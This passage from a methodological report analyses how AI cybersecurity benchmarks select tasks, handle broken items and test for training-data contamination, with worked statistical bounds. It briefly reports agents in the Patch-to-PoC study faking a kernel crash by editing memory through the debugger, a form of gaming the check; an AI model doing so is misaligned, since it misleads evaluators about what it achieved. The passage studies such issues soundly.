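CyberGym also contains only flaws that crash visibly. Its programs run with *sanitizers*, checks that the compiler adds to stop a program and report an error when, for example, it writes outside its own memory. The model therefore gets immediate feedback on whether an input has crashed the program. The missing permission check in CVE-Bench's WordPress example would not cause a crash. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their choice limits the benchmark mainly to C and C++ programs. They defend it on the grounds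 that memory errors account for more than 70% of high-severity vulnerabilities in reports from Google, Microsoft and Mozilla. The share is presumably much lower in web applications.

Every task also has a known solution, because OSS-Fuzz stored an input that triggers the flaw. This input shows that the task is solvable, but requiring one excludes flaws that random inputs don't reach. The remaining flaws can still be hard to find and reproduce. Fuzzing takes a median of 324 days to reveal a vulnerability in an OSS-Fuzz project, according to research that Wang and colleagues cite, and the best systems they tested in 2025 solved about 20% of the tasks. A high CyberGym score is good evidence of skill at reproducing memory errors in well-known C and C++ projects, but weaker evidence of skill with other software. Adding more tasks from OSS-Fuzz wouldn't change that.

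An early, much-quoted experiment by Richard Fang and colleagues at the University of Illinois had a similar problem on a smaller scale. In 2024, they gave a GPT-4 agent 15 known vulnerabilities. The agent exploited 13 (87%) when given the catalogue descriptions and one (7%) without them. The researchers had chosen only flaws they could reproduce in open-source software. Chris Rohlf, a security researcher, objected that simple exploits for most of these flaws were already public and that the agent could have found them through web search. Fang and colleagues argued that 11 of the 15 flaws became public only after GPT-4's training data ended. That is an argument against contamination, but the agent could still have looked up solutions online. Even if all 13 successes were genuine, the Wilson interval for 13 out of 15 is 62% to 96%, and it applies only to flaws chosen in the same way.

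Some benchmark makers also limit the size of the code. CyberGym does not, and its projects can have thousands of files and millions of lines. Liu and colleagues began with 744 candidates from a public vulnerability database. To keep the experiments manageable, they discarded every project with a repository larger than 30 megabytes. This removed 520 candidates, or 70%, and further criteria reduced the remaining 224 to 80. Thirty megabytes of plain text would still fill about 10,000 printed pages, so a model may not be able to read even the projects they kept whole. But the agents did worst on services with many components, and the largest applications probably have the most, so the agents' scores would probably have been lower without the limit.

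### The fifteen tasks missing from InterCode-CTF

InterCode-CTF has 100 tasks, but different testers have run 100, 90, 85, 81 and 79 of them. In December 2024, the research group Palisade reported in *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* that its best agent had solved 81 of 85 tasks, or 95%. An appendix lists the 15 dropped tasks by number. Twelve needed unavailable internet resources, two required the ability to see images, and one was broken because the information on a website no longer matched the flag.

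A reader can put limits on the effect of such omissions without knowing anything about the missing tasks. If a system solved s of n tasks and the testers dropped another d, its score on the full list must lie between

s/(n + d) and (s + d)/(n + d).

The lower bound counts every dropped task as a failure, and the upper bound counts every one as a success. For Palisade's agent, the bounds are 81% and 96%. Palisade compared its result with earlier results from the original InterCode test of GPT-4, Google DeepMind's test of Gemini 1.0, and EnIGMA, an agent with special interactive tools. The table shows all four results.

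| System | Reported result | All missing tasks failed | All missing tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, original test | 40 of 100 (40%) | 40% | 40% |
| Gemini 1.0 | 24 of 81 (30%) | 24% | 43% |
| EnIGMA | 72 of 100 (72%) | 72% | 72% |
| Palisade's best agent | 81 of 85 (95%) | 81% | 96% |

Palisade's agent did better than EnIGMA even under the least favourable assumption, but its reported 23-point lead could be anywhere from 9 to 24 points on the full list. Palisade also allowed five attempts per task, so its figure is a pass@5.

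Palisade reran GPT-4 as a baseline, using a design close to the original one. In a single attempt, GPT-4 solved 40 tasks, the same number as in the original test, so the shorter task list alone raised its score from 40% to 47%.

Both bounds are extreme, but the reasons for the omissions help narrow the range. If an internet resource no longer exists, nobody can solve the task, so counting it as a failure would understate the model's ability. The same is true of the broken task. But a person could solve the two image tasks, and perhaps a model with image input could too. An evaluator who drops the 13 impossible tasks and counts the two image tasks as failures gets 81 out of 87, or 93%. The 95% was therefore a fair measure of the agent's performance on the tasks that worked, but not on the benchmark as published.

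The omissions had a larger effect on individual categories. The original list contained four tasks on binary exploitation (attacking a compiled program), and GPT-4 had solved none of them. Palisade's list contained one, which its agent solved, and Palisade counted binary exploitation among the categories it had "saturated".

Competent testers can also disagree about which tasks to drop. According to Palisade, DeepMind left out the same 15 tasks and seven more. That would leave 78 tasks, but DeepMind's reported score is out of 81, so one of the two accounts must be slightly wrong. On those 78 tasks, Palisade's agent would have scored between 95% and 100%, depending on how many of its four failures were among the seven dropped. The choice of tasks hardly matters for such a strong agent, but a weaker one could gain or lose several points.

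### Impossible tasks that stay in

Leaving faulty tasks on the list lowers scores. In *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), government institutes from several countries tested two open-source models on 79 InterCode tasks, with ten runs per task. A language model then searched the transcripts for obstacles. The average pass rate was below 50% on about 40 tasks, and the search flagged failed internet access in almost all of these but in very few of the easier ones.

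The scores suggest that the missing internet connection did not cause most of the failures. If all 40 hard tasks had been impossible, no model could have scored above 39 out of 79, or 49%. In a set of runs at a temperature of 1.0, the two models averaged 56.5% and 67.5%, so both must have solved some of the hard tasks at least some of the time. A model that is stuck on a task may try to download a tool or look for help online, and the automated search would flag that too. In such cases, the failed connection results from the task's difficulty rather than causing it. Seah and colleagues warn that the search both misses problems and reports some that aren't there.

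Some tasks seem to have been impossible in this environment. Both models failed Task 7 in all ten runs, and in one transcript an agent could not download a file that the testers could open in an ordinary browser. Palisade did not drop its Task 7, and its agents could reach websites. If both teams numbered the tasks the same way, the task that was impossible here was fair in Palisade's harness. A list of broken tasks therefore can't be copied from one evaluation to another without checking.

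Another task's instructions called a file "encrypt.txt" when its real name was "encrypt.py". Seah and colleagues blame this mistake for four failures in ten attempts and recommend excluding results with such errors. However, a transcript excerpt includes a directory listing with the correct name, so an agent could recover from the mistake. Correcting the instructions and rerunning the task would be better than dropping it. Palisade made a correction and reran a task whose flag had the wrong format.

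The joint exercise also shows why testers should not exclude individual runs after the fact. A keyword search for phrases such as "Timeout" and "Service unavailable" found possible technical faults in 13% of one model's failed runs and 40% of the other's. Seah and colleagues say that agents could still have solved the affected tasks by other routes, but that the faults may have made the measured success rates too low. They suggest that testers consider excluding tasks on which agents repeatedly hit such faults and fail.

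If the testers instead removed only the failed runs with a suspected fault, the weaker model's score would rise from 56.5% to about 68% and the stronger model's from 67.5% to about 70%, using the pass rates above as a rough guide. The stronger model's lead would shrink from 11 points to about two. Both models worked in the same environment, so the difference in the number of faults must come largely from what they did there. Excluding those runs would remove part of the real difference between the models. If a task is faulty, the testers should drop it for both models, including the runs that succeeded.

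### When a task may be left out

Leaving out a task is easiest to justify when there is proof, independent of any model's failure, that nobody could have solved it. Zhang and colleagues checked that Cybench's tasks could be solved before they ran any model. Many published CTF challenges are so complex that they can't be built or solved from the available files, so Cybench includes solution scripts, which automated tests run to confirm that the tasks still work. The researchers also chose competitions without relying on model results. They picked professional-level competitions because earlier benchmarks had used school and university ones, and limited them to 2022 to 2024 so that fewer solutions would be in the training data.

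Whether a tester can leave out tasks that need a missing tool depends on the claim. A tester who wants to know what a model can do with a text terminal can leave out tasks that require images. But if the claim is about how dangerous the model is to other people's systems, the tester should keep them, since an attacker could easily give the model the missing tool. In that case it is best to add the tool to the harness. If that is impossible, the tester can report the result on the remaining tasks together with the two bounds.

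Two lists of sound tasks can differ in difficulty even if both were chosen without looking at model results. In Cybench, human solving times are spread roughly evenly over a logarithmic scale. Without hints, none of the models that Zhang and colleagues tested solved a task that had taken the fastest human team more than 11 minutes, while most attempts at the quicker tasks succeeded. The score therefore depended largely on how many quick tasks were on the list. But because each task comes with a human time, readers can also see the longest human time among the tasks a model solved, which depends less on the mix of tasks.

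Published counts allow readers to check whether testers followed their own rules. Lee, Bae and Yun (2026), in *CTFusion*, prepared NYU CTF Bench for a comparison with live competitions. They counted 210 problems, where the benchmark's makers give 200, and tested 180. They set aside four because they had used them while developing their own software, which is a good reason, since the software might have worked unusually well on those four. In another 26 they found faults:

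- nine lacked the files needed to start them;
- seven relied on internal network addresses or unavailable links;
- five lacked essential parts;
- five departed from the usual format, for example by including fake flags.

The total of 180 is correct only if Lee and colleagues dropped all 26 problems. But they write that they excluded only those they could not recover. A table in their appendix marks ten as rebuilt, and they say they kept the five with unusual formats because the original authors had apparently intended them that way. That leaves 11 to exclude, so the list should have 195 problems.

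It isn't clear what happened to the other 15 problems. If they were missing from the test, the best combination of model and agent, which solved 35 of 180 problems (19.4%), would score between 18% and 26% on all 195. Counting missing problems could raise a low score like this one more than it could lower it. Palisade's 95% could hardly rise but could fall a long way.

The live competitions in the same study were partly a convenience sample. Lee and colleagues found 192 online competitions held between January and August 2025 and chose five. All five ran on CTFd, a popular software platform for such events, and gave programs direct access to the challenges. These technical requirements are sensible, but they don't ensure that the five were typical in difficulty.

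### Dropping what models find easy

*The state of AI for security*, a September 2026 post by Amazon's cloud division, AWS, introduces the Deception Benchmark, which selects samples partly by whether models fail on them. Each code sample is either vulnerable or looks vulnerable but is safe, for example because another part of the system blocks the attack. A model has to decide which, in a single pass and without tools. The developers generated samples, tested them on leading models, made them harder and repeated the process, and they did not keep samples that a model got right easily.

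Such a filter can make a rare error look common. Suppose a model wrongly flags one safe sample in ten as vulnerable. If a benchmark's only safe samples were the ones it flagged, its false-alarm rate there would be 100%. The AWS filter was less extreme, but it also pushed false-alarm rates up. When AWS simply asked 12 models for a verdict, they flagged between 41% and 99% of the safe samples as vulnerable.

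AWS concludes that an alarm was about as likely to be wrong as right. That is true for these samples, of which half are vulnerable and half are safe but designed to look vulnerable. In an ordinary code review, the safe code would be less deceptive, but there would be much more of it for each real flaw. The benchmark results therefore don't show whether the share of correct alarms would be higher or lower there.

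AWS says it calibrated the benchmark to the strongest models. This makes sense if the aim is to leave room for improvement and tell those models apart, because samples that every model gets right don't help with either. But the filter may also distort the ranking. Models that were used to choose the samples are at a disadvantage because the developers removed samples those models found easy, while other models may find some of the remaining samples easy.

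In the direct test, Claude Opus 5 was right on 77.3% of the samples and the next best model on 62.9%. When the prompt asked for proof that an attack would work, Claude Opus 5 led the second-best model by less than two points. Claude Opus 5 may be better at the direct test, or it may not have been one of the models used for filtering. AWS's post doesn't name those models.

A second filter probably raised the scores. Several reviewers examined each label independently, and when they could not agree, AWS moved the sample to an unscored pool. This pool now holds 5,127 of the 14,822 samples. They are mixed in with the scored ones, and AWS keeps all the labels secret. Removing disputed samples prevents wrong labels, but it also removes many samples that are likely to be difficult for models.

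AWS reports that people checked 100 randomly chosen scored samples and found no wrong labels. By the Wilson method, that result is compatible with a labeling error rate of up to 3.7%, or about 360 of the 9,695 scored samples. Mislabeling at that rate would not explain false-alarm rates of 41% and higher.

Readers of a news report may not realise how much the selection matters. Help Net Security's *AWS puts AI vulnerability detection to the test* mentions that easy samples were excluded and warns against applying the results to complete security products. But its headline includes the phrase "false positives pile up", and anyone who reads only the headline will probably assume this refers to ordinary code.

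### Running only part of a benchmark

Large benchmarks are expensive to run, so testers may want to run only some tasks. In *Evaluating More with Less*, Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues (2026) compared 14 ways of choosing tasks, using ten benchmarks for AI agents. The benchmarks cover programming, web browsing and similar work, but not security. The methods all choose tasks without running the agent under test or looking at past results.

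Selecting tasks without consulting an agent's results can still change its score a great deal. When Asgari and colleagues chose a fifth of the 500 software repairs in SWE-bench Verified at random, the agent GPT 5.2 Codex failed 27.4% of them. When they had a language model rate the difficulty of the tasks and put the hardest first, the same agent failed 53.0%. The second method is useful for finding an agent's weaknesses quickly but not for estimating its score on the whole benchmark.

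For that purpose, sorting the tasks into categories and taking one from each in turn was the best method on five of the ten benchmarks at this budget. The categories combine features such as the repository, the length of the description and whether it contains an error message. With GPT 5.2 Codex, running 100 tasks gave a score within 0.8 points of the result for all 500 and reduced the cost from $225 to $47.

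This one example could easily be luck. Scores on random samples of 100 tasks would have a standard deviation of about 4 points, and about one in six would come as close. The comparisons across many agents and benchmarks are better evidence for the method. A random sample is still right on average by construction, and its error can be calculated. Taking tasks from each category in turn gives a small category as much weight as a large one until the small one runs out, which could bias the estimate on another benchmark.

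Asgari and colleagues also tried a method from earlier work that uses only other agents' past results and picks the tasks that about half of those agents solved. These tasks are good for ranking agents, because tasks that nearly every agent solves or fails do little to distinguish between them. But an average agent will score around 50% on the selected tasks whatever its score on the whole benchmark, so the percentage is of little use except for ranking.

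How much a tester can save by running only some of a benchmark's tasks depends on the benchmark's size. A fifth of CyberGym is about 300 tasks, which is enough for a useful estimate if they come from many different projects, but a fifth of Cybench is only eight tasks.

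## Comparing scores on tasks published before and after training

Outsiders can check records of how tasks were selected, but they usually can't check for contamination directly because AI developers rarely publish what they trained a model on. Researchers instead compare a model's scores on tasks whose solutions were public before its knowledge cutoff with its scores on tasks whose solutions appeared later. If the model has memorized solutions, it should do better on the first group.

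Researchers who train their own models can deal with contamination more directly. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Vulnerability Patch Localization*, trained three existing systems to find the code change that repaired a known flaw. Before training, they compared the training data with their test set of 750 vulnerabilities and removed every CVE that appeared in both. Only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can do this for GPT, Claude and Gemini, so outside testers have to rely on the training cutoff date.

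### What the comparison assumes

Suppose that a model with no memory of any solution would solve a share a of the older tasks and a share b of the newer ones, and that remembered solutions add m to its score on the older tasks. The comparison then gives

score on older tasks − score on newer tasks = (a − b) + m.

This equals m only if a and b are the same, meaning both groups of tasks are equally difficult for the model. Vulnerabilities may get harder over time because people find the easy ones first, and competition organisers may write harder challenges as players improve. Either trend would create a gap without any contamination. The model may also know older software better, since its training data contained the code and years of discussion about it. This knowledge helps on older tasks even if the model never saw their solutions.

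The comparison also depends on accurate dates. Developers usually state a single training cutoff, but they continue to train a model after the main phase, and the later data may include solutions to some of the supposedly new tasks. A task's date can also mislead, because a fix and its public explanation may be published months apart. Xu and colleagues reran a tool that finds fixes by following links from vulnerability databases. For 59 of 1,295 vulnerabilities, the pages that led to the fix appeared more than 100 days after it, and for another 139 they appeared 10 to 100 days after it.

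Wrong dates tend to make contamination look smaller than it is. Suppose memory adds 20 points on tasks whose solutions were in the training data. If the training data included solutions to three-quarters of the older tasks and a tenth of the newer ones, the expected gap is 15 − 2 = 13 points instead of 20. Differences in difficulty have a less predictable effect, because they can widen, close or reverse the gap.

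### One hundred flaws in the Linux kernel

*Patch-to-PoC* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes a fairly clean comparison of this kind. Its tasks come from KernelCTF, a Google programme that pays researchers for working attacks on the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Of 116 published cases, Pu and colleagues kept the 100 whose fix is in the main version of Linux and whose vulnerable kernel started in their test setup. The model receives the fix and has to write a program that crashes the vulnerable kernel. It can read the source code, run programs on a virtual machine and use a debugger, but it has no internet access. Four times, an agent used the debugger to fake a crash, for example by changing the kernel's memory, and Pu and colleagues counted these attempts as failures.

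They tested GPT-5.1 Codex at medium reasoning effort and GPT-5.1 Codex Max at the highest effort, with one run per task. Both models have a stated cutoff of 30 September 2024. Developers submitted 58 of the repairs before that date and 42 after it.

| Model | Before the cutoff | After the cutoff | Difference | 95% interval for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Codex, medium effort | 28 of 58 (48.3%) | 19 of 42 (45.2%) | 3 points | −17 to 23 points |
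| GPT-5.1 Codex Max, highest effort | 34 of 58 (58.6%) | 22 of 42 (52.4%) | 6 points | −13 to 26 points |

The intervals in the table are not from the paper. They use the normal approximation, in which the standard error of a difference between two separate groups is

√[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂].

This comes to about 10 points for both models. The approximation works reasonably well here because neither group is tiny and all four rates are near 50%. A method based on Wilson intervals moves the ends of the interval by only about a point. Pu and colleagues used Fisher's exact test, which gives the probability of a difference at least this large if the cutoff had no effect. That probability was 0.84 for the first model and 0.55 for the second, well above the usual threshold of 0.05.

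Pu and colleagues also checked whether the two groups were equally difficult. Race conditions, flaws that depend on the exact timing of two operations, are much harder to reproduce. The stronger model succeeded on 29% of them and on 64% of the other flaws. Race conditions make up 24% of both groups. Out-of-bounds errors, where a program reads or writes past the end of a block of memory, are easier to reproduce than errors where it uses memory it has already released. Out-of-bounds errors make up 15.5% of the older group and 17.5% of the newer one. This is a better check than most studies of this kind make, but it doesn't compare how often the programmer's note on the repair explained how to trigger the flaw before and after the cutoff. That may matter, because both models succeeded in six of the eight cases with such an explanation.

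Pu and colleagues conclude that success "is not sensitive" to the cutoff, which goes further than the data allow. Memory is unlikely to have given the stronger model an advantage of more than about 26 points on the older tasks, but it could have given an advantage of 10 or even 20 points. A test of this size has an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of about 28 points. Detecting a 10-point difference equally often would take roughly 400 tasks in each group. Luck alone can produce gaps like the ones in the table. When the researchers repeated all 100 tasks with the stronger model, its overall score fell from 56% to 52%.

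Both models did slightly better on the older tasks, but this is weak evidence of contamination. They worked on the same 100 tasks, so any difference in difficulty between the older and newer ones would probably have affected both models.

The study does show that GPT-5.1 Codex Max can succeed without remembering a solution, because it reproduced 22 flaws whose repairs came after its cutoff. The Wilson interval for its success rate on such tasks is 38% to 67%. In 16 cases across the two models, the model's first program worked immediately, which suggested that memory might be involved. Six of those cases (38%) came after the cutoff, close to the share of newer tasks among all successes (40%).

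Two problems with the dates could have made the gap too small. Pu and colleagues sorted the tasks by the date of the repair, but Google publishes explanations and attack code only after a waiting period, so the solutions to some tasks dated before the cutoff may have appeared after it. OpenAI also released these models at least ten months after September 2024, and later rounds of training may have included newer material. Either problem could reduce a moderate effect to a difference of a few points, though neither would make a large effect disappear entirely.

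### Challenges with and without an official solution

*AICrypto* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which is by a different group from the one behind CyberGym, compares tasks that have a solution available with tasks that don't. Its benchmark includes 150 cryptography CTF challenges, in which the model typically has to find a weakness in an encryption program and use it to recover the flag. The organisers' official solution is online for 85 of these challenges but not for the other 65. The researchers tested 17 models, with three attempts per challenge.

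All 17 models did worse on the challenges with official solutions than on the rest. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 40 of the 85 with solutions (47%) and 44 of the other 65 (68%). OpenAI's o3 solved 42% and 58%, and GPT-4.1 solved 20% and 29%. The median gap was 16 percentage points. For the weakest model, DeepSeek-V3, the paper gives 10.59% for both groups, but the second figure must be an error, because nine solved out of 65 is 13.8%.

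The result doesn't support Wang and colleagues' conclusion that contamination "has not meaningfully inflated model performance". Gemini 2.5 Pro scored higher on the challenges without a published solution, with a 95% interval for the difference of 5 to 36 points. Access to solutions can hardly make a model this much worse, so the two groups almost certainly differ in difficulty. Perhaps organisers are more likely to publish solutions for their harder challenges, or the larger competitions are both harder and better documented. If Gemini would have solved 37% of the 85 challenges without remembering any solutions, and memory added ten points, its score would be the observed 47%. The data can't distinguish this from no contamination.

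To estimate human performance, the researchers had already used the original competitions' scoreboards to get the top ten participants' success rates on 100 of the challenges. Comparing those rates between the two groups would have shown whether the challenges with official solutions were also harder for people, and roughly by how much.

Challenges without an official solution may also be contaminated, because players often post their own solutions on blogs and on CTFtime, a website that tracks such competitions. Conversely, some challenges with an official solution may be too recent for the model to have seen it. Of the 150 challenges, 102 date from 2024 or 2025, and GPT-4.1's training data, which has a stated cutoff of June 2024, should include none of the 22 from 2025. Both problems make the two groups more alike in what the model could have seen, which would shrink any difference in scores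 caused by contamination. Splitting the challenges by date as well as by available solution would deal with the second problem, but the groups would then be small.

### Old competitions against live ones

Lee and colleagues compared NYU CTF Bench, whose challenges date from 2017 to 2023, with five competitions held in July and August 2025. They entered AI agents while the competitions were running, so no solutions were public. They combined three models (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash) with two agent harnesses and allowed up to three attempts per challenge. On average, the six combinations solved 14.4% of the old challenges and 6.3% of the new ones.

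Chance in the choice of tasks probably doesn't fully explain the lower score on new challenges. The best combination solved 35 of 180 old challenges and, judging by the published percentages, 17 of 176 new ones, a difference of 10 percentage points with an interval from 3 to 17. The true uncertainty is larger because the new challenges come from only five events and challenges by the same organisers tend to be similar.

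Difficulty is the bigger problem. Lee and colleagues measured it by the weights that CTFtime gives competitions in its team rankings. These weights depend on participation, results and a community vote, and they average 31.6 for the old events and 39.6 for the live ones. In the main text they call the two "broadly comparable", but in an appendix they acknowledge that the live competitions are harder on average by this measure. The weights are also crude, because a well-known competition can have many easy challenges and an obscure one can have very hard ones.

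The live average also combines very different events. Three of the five have weights of around 25, lower than the average for the old events, while UIUCTF has 69 and SekaiCTF has 55. At SekaiCTF, only one of the six combinations earned a place in the ranking, which suggests that the others solved none of its 37 challenges. Without SekaiCTF, the average on live challenges would rise to just under 8%, still well below 14.4%, so that event alone doesn't explain the gap. A fairer comparison would match old and new challenges by how many human teams solved them.

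The ratio of scores on old challenges to scores on new ones was similar for all three models, at 2.4 for GPT-4.1 and Gemini and 2.2 for Claude. This similarity is at most weak evidence against memory as the main cause of the gap. Three companies trained the models on different data, so memory might have produced more varied ratios, but all three could have collected the same public write-ups. The ratios are also very uncertain because the models solved so few live challenges.

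Lee and colleagues say that they cannot separate difficulty from contamination, and they call their analysis "suggestive rather than conclusive". They are less careful in their conclusion, where they say that static benchmarks inflate success rates. Their comparison by date doesn't establish this, although their experiments with web search and altered instructions offer more direct evidence. The comparison does show that a score on NYU CTF Bench would have poorly predicted how these agents did in the five competitions, whether the cause was difficulty or contamination.

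### The dispute over EVMbench

Soon after the release of EVMbench, a smart-contract benchmark, critics objected that the models could have seen the answers. The benchmark takes its vulnerabilities from public audit reports, which describe each flaw. In detection mode, the agent writes its own audit report, and a language model checks whether it mentions the known flaws. An agent that remembers the original report therefore already knows most of what it has to write.

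On 2 March, the security firm OpenZeppelin (2026) published a review of the EVMbench dataset. The firm sells smart contract audits and is developing its own AI tools, so it has a commercial interest in how people judge such benchmarks. It noted that most of the audits in the dataset date from 2024 and 2025, and it gave training cutoffs of May 2025 for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and August 2025 for GPT-5.2. EVMbench blocks internet access during the test, so models can't look up the audit reports, but they could still recall any they saw in training. The benchmark's developers also added a marker string so that AI developers can filter its files out of future training data. As OpenZeppelin notes, the marker can't remove audit reports from models already trained on them.

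This is a good argument that exposure was likely. OpenZeppelin did not test whether it raised any scores.

The firm's second complaint was about the answers themselves. Its researchers looked at audits from after August 2025, where memory was least likely to play a role, and concluded that four supposedly serious flaws don't exist:

- The first lets an attacker withdraw funds repeatedly before the contract has updated its records. OpenZeppelin replies that every withdrawal still reduces the attacker's balance in the end, and that the whole transaction fails if the balance is too low.
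- The second reuses a signed payment voucher on another network. The signature already includes the identity of the network, so it would not be valid there.
- The third depends on a subtraction that goes below zero and wraps around to a huge number. The contract's programming language has stopped such calculations with an error since version 0.8.
- The fourth cancels the same order twice for a double refund. The first cancellation deletes the owner's address, and the second fails without it.

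Anyone with the code can check these technical claims. OpenZeppelin adds that four such errors are enough to "meaningfully reshape any tool's score". The published results suggest a smaller effect. In the re-evaluation by Peng and colleagues, the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, found 57 of the 120 flaws (47.5%). Without the four disputed flaws, it would score between 53 and 57 out of 116, or 46% to 49%. It would keep its lead, because the second-best agent found only 45. The order could change among the seven configurations that found 33 to 35 flaws, but most of these results come from a single run, so their order means little anyway.

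The disputed flaws matter more for a comparison by date, because only about four of the 40 repositories are newer than August 2025. All four disputed flaws come from three audits of code for Tempo, a blockchain project, so these audits probably account for most of the newer repositories. Another recent task, whose name dates it to October 2025, has two flaws, and none of the 26 configurations that Peng and colleagues tested found either. Researchers can't measure contamination with a comparison group like this.

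Peng and colleagues therefore added the 22 real-world thefts, which all happened after mid-February 2026 and after the release of every model they tested. By using release dates, they didn't have to trust the stated training cutoffs, since a developer can't train a model on events that happen after its release. They included only cases with a single serious flaw, available source code and an attack they could reproduce.

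If memory had inflated the EVMbench scores, and the tasks were otherwise equal, agents should have detected a smaller share of the flaws in the new cases. Seven of the eight configurations detected a larger share. Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 47.5% to 65% (13 of the 20 cases that the researchers could grade), and GLM-5 rose from 21% to 43%. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro with custom tools fell, from 37.5% to 30%.

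The exploitation results showed the opposite pattern. The best agent on EVMbench, Claude Sonnet 4.6, fully completed nine of 16 exploitation tasks. On the new cases, five agents attempted each of the 22 thefts once, and all 110 attempts failed. Even so, the Wilson interval for a single agent with no successes in 22 cases extends to 15%.

Differences in difficulty can explain both results, but contamination can't. The flaws in the new cases were probably easier to detect and harder to exploit. Each case had only one flaw, serious enough that a thief had found and used it, and all or nearly all agents detected the flaw in six of the cases. To exploit a flaw, the agents had to work out the state of a real blockchain, obtain the necessary tokens and make a profit without hints. Contamination may still have raised the EVMbench scores in either mode, but these comparisons can't show by how much.

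### Why the results disagree

The table shows the main comparisons. A positive difference means the model did better on the tasks whose solutions it was more likely to have seen. The intervals are probably too narrow, especially for the live competitions and EVMbench, because they are calculated as if all tasks were independent.

| Comparison | Model | Difference in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
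| Kernel flaws before and after the cutoff (Pu and colleagues) | GPT-5.1 Codex Max | 6 | −13 to 26 |
| Cryptography challenges with and without an official solution (Wang and colleagues) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | −21 | −36 to −5 |
| Old and live competitions (Lee and colleagues) | GPT-4.1 with the EnIGMA harness | 10 | 3 to 17 |
| EVMbench and recent thefts, detection (Peng and colleagues) | Claude Opus 4.6 | −18 | −40 to 5 |
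| EVMbench and recent thefts, complete exploits (Peng and colleagues) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 56 | 29 to 77 |

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in task difficulty. Only Pu and colleagues took both groups of tasks from the same source, split them by date and checked that the known causes of difficulty were evenly spread between the groups. They also found the smallest difference of the five comparisons. The others compared one collection of tasks with another, or documented challenges with undocumented ones, and found large differences in both directions.

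How much a remembered solution helps also depends on the kind of task. In a CTF challenge, the published solution often ends with the flag itself, a short string that the model only has to repeat. An audit report is nearly as useful for detection, since the agent can describe the flaw in its own words. Kernel exploit code is long and written for a particular kernel, and the model has to produce a version that works on the test machine. Even a model that remembers the general idea may have to work out most of the exploit itself. Contamination therefore probably affects kernel results less than CTF scores, even if all the solutions were in the training data.

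The form and number of published copies probably matter too. Solutions to the challenges in NYU CTF Bench have been online for years in blogs, code repositories and a Python package that contains all the flags. A model trained on many copies of an answer is more likely to have memorized it than one trained on a single explanation published shortly before its cutoff.

These results may not apply to newer models, since none of the models compared came out after February 2026. Remembering a solution can only help a model on tasks it would otherwise fail. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed most of the challenges in NYU CTF Bench, so remembered solutions could have raised their scores a lot. A stronger model may have seen more solutions but need fewer of them.

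Testing two models with different training cutoffs on the same tasks would help separate contamination from differences in task difficulty. Suppose the newer model beats the older one by 10 points on tasks published after both cutoffs, but by 18 points on tasks published between the cutoffs. Unequal difficulty affects both models, so the extra eight points would suggest that the newer model memorized some solutions. The comparison needs many tasks in each period, and it can still mislead because a stronger model may gain more on some kinds of task than on others.

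Benchmarks rarely have that many, and the number of usable tasks shrinks with every new model. Pu and colleagues had 42 tasks from after September 2024. Their collection ends in November 2025, so none of its 100 tasks would be new for a model with a training cutoff at the end of that year.

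## Experiments and transcript audits on access to published answers

A model may score higher on old tasks than on new ones because it remembers published answers or because the old tasks are easier. Researchers can rule out a difference in difficulty by keeping the tasks the same and changing what the model may use, for example by giving it web access or telling it to ignore what it remembers. They can also check the transcripts, the step-by-step records of each run, for places where the model found or repeated a published answer.

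### Asking for the flag without the work

The simplest test of whether a model has memorized answers is to ask for them without letting it work on the tasks. Most flags are long, odd strings, so a model is unlikely to guess one correctly. *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* reports such a test in an appendix. Palisade's researchers were suspicious of their InterCode-CTF results, which were far above earlier ones, and an agent based on GPT-3.5 Turbo had sometimes submitted flags from other tasks when it was stuck. They asked the agent to submit flags without solving the tasks, with up to 12 turns for each, and it got nine right.

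It isn't clear how many of the nine the agent remembered. It needed only one or two turns for seven of them, which the researchers took to mean that these tasks were simple. An agent may ignore the instruction and solve an easy task. Two of the seven are also the same challenge, which the benchmark lists twice. However, the test would miss a model that remembers how to solve a challenge but not its flag. Palisade concluded that the experiment had not settled its concerns and that GPT's training data probably included part of the benchmark.

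Remembered flags can't explain much of Palisade's best score of 81 out of 85 (95%), though. Even if the agent remembered all nine flags, counting those tasks as failures lowers the score to 72 out of 85 (85%), and excluding them leaves it at 72 out of 76 (95%).

CAISI has similar evidence from ordinary test runs. Models often guess flags by combining words from the task description. All 14 models in CAISI's chart of this behaviour did so on at least one of the 40 Cybench tasks, and some did so in most of their runs. None of the guesses was correct, so these models, with GPT-5 among the newest, apparently could not recite Cybench flags when they were stuck. They may still have remembered methods, and CAISI's reviewers might not have recognised a remembered flag as a guess.

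### Telling a model to ignore what it knows

Lee and colleagues ran 180 challenges from NYU CTF Bench with and without an instruction telling the agent not to use "any pre-trained knowledge or direct information about this assignment" and to rely only on its own reasoning. They ran both versions with D-CIPHER, one of the two agent harnesses from their comparison with live competitions. With the instruction, GPT-4.1 solved 17 challenges instead of 26, and Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 18 instead of 23.

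This fall of 3.9 percentage points could be due to chance. If the two sets of results came from separate groups of tasks, the 95% interval would run from a fall of 8.6 points to a rise of 0.8, and chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about one time in ten.

A paired test would be better because both versions used the same challenges. It counts only those whose result changed. There were 14 more losses than gains, but the totals don't show how many gains there were. If there were none, the probability of a difference this large by chance would be about 1 in 8,000. With more than about 15 gains, the difference would not be significant at the usual 5% level.

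Even a real difference would not isolate the effect of remembered solutions. A model that followed the instruction literally would also stop using ordinary techniques, because everything it knows about security is pre-trained knowledge. Lee and colleagues meant to leave general security knowledge available, but they didn't write that into the instruction. The instruction may also have made the agent give up sooner. A model can't choose to forget an answer, so it may have used remembered solutions anyway. If it did, the experiment would understate their effect.

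Lee and colleagues conclude that a significant part of D-CIPHER's success probably came from contamination. They could have checked this by giving the agent the same instruction on challenges from live competitions, which no model could have remembered. If scores had also fallen there, that would have shown that the instruction itself made the agent worse.

### Giving a model the wrong location

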